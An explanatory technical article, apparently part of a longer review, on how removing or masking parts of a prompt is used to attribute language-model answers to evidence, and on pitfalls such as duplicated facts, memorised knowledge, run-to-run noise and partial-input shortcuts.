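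The lower accuracy in that last result may come from misleading evidence rather than strange inputs. Sampled words can make fluent text with the wrong meaning, for example by turning "a brilliant film" into "a dull film".

Counterfactual Training raised BERT's accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between operators. On complete inputs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Importance scores also changed greatly. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, a random search for the most damaging deletions lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points, but the retrained model's by only 31.6. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions that push confidence to an extreme. However, the retrained model may also use the evidence differently, so unfamiliar inputs may not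 account for the whole gap.

Researchers who train a model on shortened inputs must also decide what the correct answers to those inputs are. Hase and colleagues keep the original label even when 95% of the tokens are gone, which trains the model to make its best guess. Deng and colleagues trained a fact-checking model to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. Both methods accustom the model to missing evidence, but the resulting models could have very different removal scores.

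### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' solution was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester ranks the features of every input by importance, removes the top share from all training and test inputs, and trains a new model on what is left. If accuracy falls much further than after random removal, the top-ranked features were informative. The fall can't be explained by unfamiliar gaps in the inputs, because the new model was trained on inputs with such gaps.

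But the result describes the new model rather than the original. Suppose every film review in a dataset contains a star rating and a written verdict, and the original model uses only the stars. After the tester removes the stars, the new model can learn to use the verdicts and do just as well. ROAR would then rate the stars as unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. The retrained networks of Li and colleagues made up for lost dimensions in the same way. The gaps left by removal can also reveal the label. If a method removes one word from positive reviews and three from negative ones, the new model can predict the label by counting the gaps.

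Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it can't check the explanation of a single answer. A later test, EVAL-X, can check a single explanation, but it uses a separate model trained on shortened inputs, which may not behave like the model that gave the answer. Counterfactual Training avoids this mismatch only if the developer deploys the retrained model.

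### Models that cannot be retrained

Users of a commercial language model usually can't retrain it on prompts with missing evidence. If they retrained an open model, they would be explaining the retrained model instead of the one they use. But without retraining, an importance score can still reflect an accidental response to a placeholder instead of anything the model learned about the evidence.

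The ranking of operators may not hold for current language models. BERT and RoBERTa had learned to fill in mask tokens before the researchers trained them as classifiers, whereas most current models learn only to predict the next token. Deleting random words also produces stranger text than deleting whole sentences. Large language models have learned from texts of many lengths, and a prompt with one passage fewer often looks like any other prompt. Deleting whole passages therefore probably gives them the least unusual input, as long as the remaining text doesn't refer to what was deleted.

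Testers can also look for accidental effects without retraining by comparing placeholders that carry roughly the same information, such as "(passage removed)", "(text missing)" and an ellipsis. If removing passage B changes the score a great deal with one placeholder and hardly at all with another, the score depends partly on the choice of placeholder.

### Does a mask token avoid the problem?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about mask tokens. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, they replaced words with a special token to measure how 50 open language models combine the words of a question, and how this changes with small formatting differences. They state that masking removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

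The tokens they used give reasons to doubt this. In place of a dedicated mask token, they chose a substitute for each model:

- For Llama 2 and Mistral, they used the token for unknown words. Tokenizers that can spell out any text in smaller pieces rarely need it.
- For Llama 3, they used a reserved token, which probably had little or no training.
- For four Qwen3 models, they used a token meant for padding images.
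- For most other Qwen models and OLMo 2, they used a token that marks the end of a text. In the middle of a question, it could signal that the words before it belong to another document.

The reserved token closely resembles the mask token in the single-word classifier, because the training data don't determine how the model responds to it.

If the substitution artefact shifted the score by the same amount for every replaced token, it would change each word's single-addition effect by that amount but cancel in the Harsanyi dividends of two or more words. Shifts that vary with the surrounding text would not cancel. A dividend of eight words combines 256 scores, so independent errors of equal size in those scores would make the dividend's error about 16 times the error in one score.

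Qin and colleagues report that when the formatting changes, interactions among many words change most. They conclude that the models represent complex patterns unstably, but accumulated errors could produce some of the same instability. Repeating the measurements with a different replacement token, or with deletion, would show how much of the pattern depends on how words are removed.

### Controls for a removal test

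The task frame should stay the same in every version of the prompt. In datasets that pair a question with a document, Hase and colleagues never remove words from the question, because it determines how the model should process the document. Qin and colleagues do remove question words. One of their examples asks which of chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles does NOT lay eggs. Masking "NOT" makes the other three options correct and the original answer wrong. It should therefore have a large effect on a competent model's support for the original answer, but that effect comes from changing the question.

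Factors should be whole units of meaning. Qin and colleagues give the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Masking only "green" leaves a sentence about some other kind of hand. In longer texts, a sentence such as "The footbridge followed two years later" may depend on an earlier one. The tester can either remove the two together or first rewrite the dependent sentence as "The footbridge opened two years after the town hall". After rewriting, the tester should check that the complete prompt still produces the original answer.

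Abstentions and invalid answers need their own counts, because a flip rate hides them. Suppose a tester deletes the same passage for two models and collects 100 answers from each:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 40 | 40 |
| Different year | 52 | 8 |
| "The passages do not say" | 5 | 50 |
| No usable answer | 3 | 2 |

Both models have a flip rate of 60%, but the first mostly guesses and the second mostly abstains. The log-probability of the original answer doesn't show this difference, so a tester who records only that may still find it worth collecting a sample of actual answers. Any instruction that allows the model to abstain belongs in the task frame, so that it also applies to the complete prompt.

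Some answers change even when the tester removes nothing. Running the complete prompt several times measures this background rate of change, and removing a passage irrelevant to the question shows how much the removal method itself adds to it.

Repeating the test with a second operator helps most if the two have different weaknesses. Deletion and blocked attention both break references, so their results can agree and both be misleading. Deletion and a matched alternative share fewer weaknesses. If the results of two operators differ, the tester should read the answers before deciding which result to trust.

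To study how a model normally operates, a matched intervention is often better than removal. It changes one property of a factor in the complete prompt and keeps everything else the same. In the jigsaw problem from Zeng and colleagues, lucky guesses of "1 hour" hid the model's need for the quantities. Halving the number of pieces instead of removing it would make the correct answer half an hour, so a model that still answered "1 hour" would be ignoring the number or miscalculating.

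Matched interventions can also test properties that deletion can't isolate. For example, a tester could change "A guidebook gives 1931" to "A blog post gives 1931" to find out whether the footbridge answer depends on the guidebook's authority. The new version should be about as long and as plausible as the old one, and the result applies only to the change the tester made. Liao and colleagues use matched interventions in their audit of AI agents.

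### Two operators in a choice task

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compare two ways of removing evidence. They asked language models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each described by four attributes. The drugs were rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that mattered most to their choice.

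The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems. The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems. The researchers treated the attribute that contributed most to a choice in the regression as the driver of that choice. The models named the same attribute only 61.0% of the time.

Freedman and Toni tested whether the named attribute or the driver had more influence in 314 cases where the two differed. They changed one attribute at a time, either dropping it from the prompt or equalising it by setting it to medium for both options. The table shows how many choices changed. The cases come from GPT-5-mini choosing drugs, Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software.

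| Attribute changed | Dropped | Equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Driver according to the regression | 186 (59.2%) | 187 (59.6%) |
| Attribute the model named | 113 (36.0%) | 96 (30.6%) |

Dropping and equalising were the only two operators, and both support the conclusion that the regression was better than the model's own report at identifying an influential attribute. Their agreement is informative because dropping safety leaves it unknown, while equalising it presents both options as moderately safe. The two operators also ranked all four attributes in the same order for both Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. For Qwen3-14B, effectiveness accounted for 43% of the total effect when dropped and 45% when equalised.

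Freedman and Toni also had the models choose a cybersecurity plan for a hospital, a task with six attributes, and used only equalising. Depending on the attribute, equalising changed 9% to 24% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 17% to 43% of the attributes the model named. For Qwen3-14B, the ranges were 11% to 23% and 18% to 42%.

A changed choice in these tests isn't a mistake, because each option in the main task starts out better on at least one attribute. If the chosen drug was better only on safety, equalising safety removes that advantage, and the model should switch.

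The operator may not have caused every change, either. When Freedman and Toni repeated the same problems with the options and attributes in different orders, two choices on the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time. That figure isn't an exact baseline, because it covers more models and includes the effect of order, but it suggests that much of the 31% to 36% for the named attributes could be ordinary variation. The 314 cases probably also include many close decisions, which are easy to reverse. In the quarter of cases where the regression's top two attributes were closest, the named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart. Both rows of the table come from the same decisions, so the gap between them is better evidence than either row alone.

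## What does it show when deleting a source changes nothing?

If deleting a source leaves the answer unchanged, so that its leave-one-out effect is near zero, the model may have ignored the source, but there are at least three other explanations. Suppose a model is asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, and one of the passages it is given is from a guidebook that says 1889. The model answers "1889" with or without the guidebook.

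| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't use the guidebook | Change 1889 to a false year in the guidebook and wherever else it appears | The model still answers "1889" |
| Another passage gives the same year | Delete all the passages that give the year together | The answer changes |
| The model knows the year from training | Ask the question without any passages | The model still answers "1889" |
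| Random variation hides a small effect | Run the unchanged prompt many times, and the shortened prompt as often | The averages differ by more than chance would explain |

Several explanations can be true at once, so one follow-up test may not be enough. If a second passage repeats the year and the model can also produce it without any source, deleting both passages still changes nothing. Repeating the unchanged prompt is a sensible first step, because the other tests also compare answers that can vary by chance.

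### The same fact in several places

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents repeat the facts that answer a question. They used a benchmark of questions about long PDF files, with the source of each answer marked. One question is about the share of voters who found a campaign dirtier than earlier ones. The marked source is a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34.

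In 19.5% of 154 questions, a necessary fact had an exact copy outside the marked place. A language model searched for the copies, and two people who checked a sample of its work found some it had missed. Correcting for this would raise the share to about 30%, although the check was small. Copies were especially common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one.

Yuan and colleagues then tested what happens when a copy remains. They gave four models six pages at a time and covered the relevant lines with gray boxes or, for the model that read only text, replaced them with a placeholder. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct. The last column is for facts that seemed to appear only once.

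| Model | Marked place covered, copy visible | Marked place and all known copies covered | Only known place covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 76 | 20 | 11 |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers survived when only the marked place was covered but failed when the copies were covered too. A tester who covered only the marked place would correctly conclude that the model didn't need it, but might wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the document. The percentages are rough because they come from 25 to 32 answers per model, on questions chosen for having copies.

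Deleting duplicates of a fact together works only if the tester finds them all. GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 19 correct answers after a supposedly unique fact was covered, all on questions it could not answer without the document. In 14 of these cases, the fact was still somewhere on the pages.

To find copies automatically, Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for passages that might repeat it, and check each one. Covering the copies it found lowered survival to 32–38% for the three smaller models. A simpler program that covered every block containing the same number or phrase lowered survival further, to 8–21%, but it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra blocks were copies. Deleting that much unrelated text could itself change an answer, so a group deletion needs a control that removes the same amount of irrelevant text. In this experiment, also covering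 random blocks changed survival by less than 5 percentage points.

Even testing every combination of deletions can't show which copy of a fact the model used. If passages A and B both give the year, the results would be the same whether the model used A, B or both.

ContextCite, which tests random subsets, avoids some of this problem because a copy is often missing when the tested passage is present, but it still divides the credit among the copies. On the same documents, the marked block received about a third of the score it would have had without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source did in the other questions.

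The problem also arises in teams of AI agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing either clone alone has no effect, so their leave-one-out effects add up to zero. To measure what the pair contributes, the tester has to remove both clones together.

Misreading a null result can make a system reject correct answers. A method called EVICT has the model decline to answer if covering the region it cites doesn't change its answer. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the marked place, this rule would reject 86% of its correct answers to questions with a copy and 16% of its correct answers to questions without one.

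### A score that discounts repetition

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeating an instruction or passage shouldn't make it look more important. They propose a score called RISE, which starts from the quantity

Δ(i) = I(C(i); T | all other units)

Here C(i) is a unit of the prompt, such as a passage, and T is the model's prediction of the next token. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much C(i) helps predict T, on average over many prompts, when all the other units are already known. The RISE score of a unit is its Δ divided by the sum of all the Δs.

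If two passages are exact copies, either one can be reconstructed from the other, so Δ is zero for both. A RISE score of zero is therefore as ambiguous as a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the passage may be irrelevant or it may be one of two copies of the decisive fact. Sengupta and colleagues motivate the score with an example in which two people tell a visitor to turn left, a third says to turn right, and the visitor turns left. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but their formula gives both zero.

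They also state that adding redundant text leaves the original units' scores unchanged. Adding an exact copy of a unit is a counterexample, since it can reduce that unit's score from a positive number to zero.

Sengupta and colleagues tested the RISE score on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts, and kept only cases in which the output stayed the same. They then compared each method's ranking of the units before and after the change, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention weights and 0.81 for a method that removes units. The researchers say lower stability is expected because RISE moves credit away from copies. But another of their tables gives RISE a stability of 0.69 to 0.74 for the same kinds of changes, so it's hard to know how stable the score is.

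A removal test on 30 prompts with overlapping passages compared how much the likelihood of the answer dropped after deleting the two highest-ranked units and after deleting the two lowest-ranked units. The difference between the drops was 3.79 for both RISE and ordinary leave-one-out, which deletes one unit at a time, with the same standard deviation. For attention weights it was −3.15. RISE therefore identified influential units better than attention weights did, but no better than leave-one-out.

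### When the model already knows the answer

Running the prompt without any passages shows whether the model can answer from parametric memory, but not whether it did so when the passages were present. Abbas and colleagues compared the two for Qwen2.5-7B, using claims with a value, such as a date, that the passages also contained. Without passages, the model could give the value for 220 claims. When the researchers put a false value in the passages, the model followed the passages on 191 of those and kept its original answer on 29.

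A model's failure to answer without passages is more informative. The model couldn't give the value without passages for 205 claims, and it kept the original value in only about 3% of these after the change.

In this substitution test, the researchers replace the original value in the passages' titles and text. If the model still gives the original value, the claim counts as coming from memory. The question must not contain that value, because the model could read it there.

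Abbas and colleagues asked each model up to 800 questions, each with five passages. They discarded 19% to 24% of the records because the new answer contained neither value. The table's second column gives the share of the remaining claims that came from memory.

| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Answers that objected to the changed passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 0.0 |
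| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 0.9 |

The rates are for false dates that were usually 18 to 40 years off. Like the 7B model's rate, the 14B model's rate depended on the size of the change, falling to 8.5% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and rising to 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may reject a date only because it is implausible, so the smallest change best indicates how it treated the original passage, which had the correct date.

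The 7B model's rate was also higher when the prompt included worked examples, at 12.6% with four and 5.4% with none. The number of retrieved passages made little difference.

An early version of the experiment reported higher rates because it changed the passages but not their titles. In one case, the text said 2029 while the title still read "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took 2016 from the title had used the prompt, but the test counted its answer as coming from memory. The researchers discovered the mistake when human raters disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. A deletion test has the same problem if it misses a copy of the evidence, because the model can use that copy and seem not to need the prompt.

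In 25.7% of its records, the 14B model gave the false value but also mentioned the true one and wrote that the source seemed wrong, a response that neither of the two labels covers. For example, when the passages said that the last season of the TV show *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the model repeated the year but added that the dates looked unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

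A false answer followed by an objection shows that the model both read the passage and knew something that contradicted it. Human raters often classified such answers as memory, probably because they look like mistakes. A tester can avoid disputes over how to classify them by counting objections separately.

### Can the size of the effect reveal memory?

Leave-one-out effects don't require the suitable value and new answer that value substitution does, but on their own they identified claims from memory poorly in the tests by Abbas and colleagues. Their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.541 to 0.667. If one claim from memory and one from the passages are drawn at random, the AUROC is the probability that the claim from memory has the smaller leave-one-out effect, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

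On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507 and leave-one-out scored 0.541. Deleting all the passages at once did better, scoring 0.619 to 0.751, probably because no copies remained.

Abbas and colleagues explain that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between two values. The effect can also be small either because the model drew the claim from memory and never needed the passage, or because it drew the claim from the passages and another one repeats it.

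The best signal that a claim came from memory was the change in the model's predictions at the disputed value when the researchers removed all the passages, with an average AUROC of about 0.79. But this signal mostly reflects whether the model can produce the claim without passages. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without them, the AUROC was only 0.651. Claims from memory are also uncommon, so a detector that ranks claims fairly well can still raise many false alarms. For every model, more than half of the flags were wrong, whatever share of claims the researchers flagged.

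### Knowledge added by training

It's usually hard to know what a model learned before a test. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports an experiment that controlled this by training three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. The researchers then used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three text segments from that collection and three from a collection they had left out of the training. They scored the segments with four attribution methods on both the original and retrained models.

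After the training, scores shifted downward for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which measure changes in the probability of the response. Scores changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations. The segments were the same before and after training, so a segment that supports the answer can still get a low removal score because of knowledge stored in the model.

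The order of the segments changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top positions carry most of the weight. Two random rankings of six segments would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest results are barely above chance. ContextCite also uses random subsets, and repeating it on an unchanged model would show how much of its disagreement comes from sampling.

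The researchers treat these changes as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model knows the content. That is a reasonable requirement for a measure of support. But a score meant to predict the effect of deletion should fall when the model no longer needs the segment.

The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which collection each segment came from. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the scores are a poor guide to whether a segment was in the training data. The result shows less about whether the model used memory, because a model can still use a segment whose content it has learned, as Qwen2.5-7B did for most of the facts it had learned.

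### How much does the answer change by itself?

The probability a model gives a fixed answer can vary between runs of the same prompt, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation can affect which tokens a model chooses, particularly when it picks them at random according to their probabilities. So if deleting a source changes the answer's probability by less than the usual difference between two identical runs, that change is not evidence that the source had an effect.

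A noise floor estimates how much the result changes when the tester changes nothing. Yuan and colleagues reran GPT-6.1 Sol on identical pages, and 3% of its answers to the questions without known copies changed between correct and incorrect. That is small compared with the 41% of correct answers that stayed correct after the first covering but became incorrect once the copies were covered too.

Detecting a rare effect takes many runs. If deleting a passage changes the answer 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a change at least once.

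Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, included a noise floor in a larger deletion test. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that reads news articles, reasons in writing, and then states a forecast and the probability that the forecast is right. For 354 questions, they deleted one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs, each with a complete prompt and a shortened one. They ran each complete and shortened prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities.

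The researchers wanted to know whether the written reasoning changes when the forecast does. Reasoning varies even between runs of the same prompt, so they first measured how similar the three unchanged runs were to each other. From that average, they subtracted the average similarity between the unchanged runs and the runs without the article. If the unchanged runs have an average similarity of 0.60 with each other and 0.52 with the runs without the article, the change in reasoning is 0.08. A result of zero means that deleting the article changed the text no more than rerunning the same prompt would.

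Changes in the stated probability correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). In 460 pairs, the probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning did not change beyond the noise floor. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that articles often influence a forecast without affecting the model's written reasoning.

That may be true, but this noise floor applies only to the reasoning. For the forecasts, they used a fixed threshold of 0.05, which random variation could easily exceed. Suppose the stated probability has a standard deviation of 0.066 between runs of the same prompt. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of 0.066 × √(2/3), or 0.054, and about 35% of deletions with no effect would still move the average by more than 0.05. The 460 high-impact pairs are also about 35% of the total, so variation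 of that size could produce as many even if no article mattered. In some of the 107 cases, the reasoning may have stayed the same because the deletion did nothing.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether the forecast is correct. In 78.5% of the 107 cases, its estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability. This suggests that the model's internal state changed along with the forecast, but it doesn't establish that deleting the article caused the change, because a chance difference between runs could affect both measurements.

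The forecast can also change while the stated probability stays the same. The questions are open-ended, so the model could name one winner with 60% confidence before the deletion and a different winner with 60% confidence afterwards. The test would record no change in the forecast.

A tester could estimate the noise floor for the forecasts by running the unchanged prompt 30 times, repeatedly drawing two separate groups of three runs, and recording the difference between the groups' average forecasts. The 95th percentile of these differences, which only about 5% of them would exceed, could replace the fixed threshold.

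The number of runs also limits what a null result can rule out. With s at 0.066 and three runs of each prompt, an average change of zero is compatible with a real effect of up to about 0.1 in either direction. Reducing that limit to 0.02 would take about 87 runs of each prompt.

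## What does it show when a small part of the evidence is enough?

A set of factors is sufficient if the model still gives its original answer when only those factors are present. The set is necessary if deleting it from the complete prompt changes the answer. Keeping only passage C of the footbridge prompt is the same experiment as deleting passages A and B together, so a set is sufficient exactly when the rest of the evidence is not necessary. A successful sufficiency test is therefore a large deletion that left the answer unchanged, and it needs the same caution as any other such deletion. If the model can guess or recall the answer from the task frame alone, even an irrelevant passage may pass the test.

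Two sets with no passage in common can both be sufficient. In the footbridge prompt, the guidebook in passage C gives 1931 directly, and passages A and B together lead to the same year. Suppose three models answer "1931" whenever C is present or A and B are both present, but get there differently:

- The copying model repeats a stated year if it finds one, and calculates only if it doesn't.
- The calculating model works out the year if it can, and copies only if it can't.
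- The checking model does both when it can and compares the results.

All three models give the same answers to all eight versions of the prompt, so no set of deletions can distinguish them. For the copying model, A and B are sufficient, but the model does not use them when it answers the complete prompt. Changing the guidebook's year to 1933 would help distinguish the models, because the copying model would answer "1933" and the calculating model would answer "1931".

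In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) designed a search for different small sets of features that each preserve a classifier's decision. The search finds one set, removes it, and looks for another among the remaining features.

### Half of the question

Researchers studying natural language inference encountered the difference between sufficient evidence and the evidence a model uses. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral label). The question has no proper answer without the premise.

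Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone. It beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, a large dataset based on image captions, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the baseline. On a dataset about the roles that words play in a sentence, it scored 86.6%, more than the best published result for models that used both premise and hypothesis.

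How crowdworkers wrote the SNLI hypotheses helps explain the result. They saw a caption and wrote one sentence for each label. An easy way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that they are sleeping. Poliak and colleagues found that words such as "sleeping" and "no" often revealed the label.

This kind of test, called a partial-input baseline, trains a new model on the shortened inputs, whereas most evidence-removal tests give shortened inputs to an existing model. A high score shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels, but not whether a model trained on both sentences uses them.

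### Clues that appear only in combination

A low score on partial input is also easy to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a dataset with an obvious shortcut that no partial-input baseline could find. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair gave the label:

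| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither word alone reveals the answer. A model given both words can get every answer right without understanding either sentence. Testing each sentence separately misses this AND case, in which the answer depends on the two words together.

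To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a model the SNLI hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% with the full input. The 4.5-point gain equals about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors.

In one of these examples, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera", and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The model wrongly predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when the word "camera" was added. The researchers looked up the training examples whose representations in the model were most similar to each input's. For the hypothesis alone, these were captions of crying boys. With "camera" added, several were captions of children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about crying.

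Feng and colleagues call the added noun an artifact because it seems useless to a human reader. That is convincing for "camera", which doesn't state anyone's expression. It is less convincing for another of their examples, where the added word is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", because a reader could reasonably treat a train as weak evidence of toys. The experiment shows that one word can be enough, but whether using that word is a mistake is a separate judgment.

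### Words that make no sense on their own

A sufficient set can also be meaningless to a reader. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues described a way to find such sets, called input reduction. It repeatedly deletes the word that seems least important to the prediction, stopping when another deletion would change the prediction.

In one example, a model read a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The researchers then removed words from the question but left the passage intact. When only the word "did" remained, the model gave the same answer with higher confidence.

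The word "did" alone does not plausibly explain the answer. The rest of the question may have mattered when it was present, and the passage may contain one phrase that looks so much like an answer that the model picks it for almost any question. A one-word question is also unlike anything in the training data. The search makes it more likely to find a question that preserves the answer by chance, because it tries many shortened questions and keeps only those that preserve the answer.

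### Do models with the full input use the clues?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, later tested models trained on both sentences. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, then kept the hypothesis and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

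The test set had 600 edited examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task. RoBERTa was right on 75% to 90% of the examples in most groups, but on only 42% of the SNLI examples changed from neutral to entailment. It averaged 73% over all the SNLI edits, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so the clues may still have misled it in some cases. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might ignore the context, but doesn't prove that it does.

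Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) described a similar test that needs no hand editing in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced the premise with one from a random example, so the premise and hypothesis were almost certainly unrelated. They used only cases where the model had originally predicted a relation, and counted how often its prediction changed.

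The results depended on the dataset. Models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed their predictions in 97% to 100% of cases, while those trained on MNLI, a larger one, did so in only 47% to 82%. But strong clues in the data didn't always lead models to ignore the rest of the input. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, models that saw only the questions did well, yet models trained on the questions and passages changed their answers in about 98% of cases or more when the passage was swapped.

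Accuracy on normal examples can fail to show the problem. T5-large, a model from Google, changed its predictions in 71.5% of the MNLI tests. After Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to its training data, it changed them in 99.7%, while its accuracy on normal examples stayed at 89.3%. Even a perfect score on this test doesn't prove careful reading, because a model that only looks for words the two sentences share would detect most random swaps.

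*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) distinguishes especially clearly between a clue being present and a judge using it. The study examined benchmarks in which an AI judge reads the log of an AI agent's work and names the step that caused a failure. In 310 of 311 logs from one text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, because of how the benchmark's developers had planted the errors. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore gave the right answer almost every time.

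Xu and Gao moved this clue by adding plausible reasoning to the later steps. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the benchmark, fell by 4 and 9 percentage points. Two smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels had scored nearly 100%, but the same change lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points. The clue alone was enough to find the right answer in all but one of the logs, but only the models trained on the benchmark depended heavily on it.

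### Text alone, image alone and both together

Some tests compare a model's answer to each part of the input with the same model's answer to the whole. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) did this with ten vision-language models, which accept images and text. One task was to name a film's genres from its poster and plot summary. The models answered with the poster alone, the summary alone and both. In a separate run with both inputs, the models predicted what they would have answered from each input alone.

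There are four possible outcomes, depending on which inputs reproduce the joint answer alone. These are the shares for the film task:

| Input that reproduces the joint answer | Actual result (%) | Models' own account (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plot summary | 25.5 | 48.8 |
| Only the poster | 16.9 | 8.3 |
| Either one | 19.6 | 28.6 |
| Neither one | 38.0 | 14.3 |

The models overestimated how often one input would be enough, especially the summary. But "neither" doesn't always mean that an answer required combining the two inputs. If the model answers "drama" from the summary alone, "comedy" from the poster alone and gives both genres when it sees both, the result is "neither" because no single input reproduces the full list, even though each genre comes from one input.

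In two mathematical tasks, the text and the image contained the same information, so a person who could read both perfectly could have used either one. For problems about the maximum flow through a network, the models predicted in 88.3% of cases that either input would produce the same answer. It did so in 54.6%, so the two inputs were not equivalent for these models.

A task with 55 driving questions shows more directly that a subset can reproduce an answer without containing the evidence for it. The researchers divided six camera views into two sets, only one of which contained the view marked as supporting the answer. When exactly one set reproduced a model's joint answer, it was the set with that view in 86.9% of cases. In the other 13.1%, only the set without it reproduced the answer. When models named a single set in their own accounts, they named the right one in 97.3% of cases. This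 suggests that they could locate the evidence, but it doesn't establish that their answers depended on it.

Javadov and colleagues also gave the models one input and asked whether the missing one would change their answer. In the film task, the models predicted a change in about 10% of cases, but adding the missing input changed the answer in about 70% (both figures are medians over models and inputs). When the answer changed, the models had typically flagged the single input as insufficient only 14% of the time.

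The 70% figure is partly due to a strict definition of change, which counts adding or dropping a single genre. With a looser definition that allowed some differences between the lists, the figure was still 63%. A model's statement that it has enough evidence is therefore much less reliable than supplying the missing evidence and checking.

### Choosing which evidence to keep

Developers also use sufficient sets to shorten long prompts. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small language models to look up facts in a context of 32 blocks, each holding one record. He blocked attention to some of the records and checked whether the models still answered correctly. He calls the set of records that determines the answer by design a causal evidence set if it passes this sufficiency test.

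If several records are copies of each other, any one of them is enough and none is necessary. Allchin therefore treats every copy as an acceptable choice instead of trying to find the one the model used. Models from different training runs agreed more closely on the set of copies as the number of copies grew.

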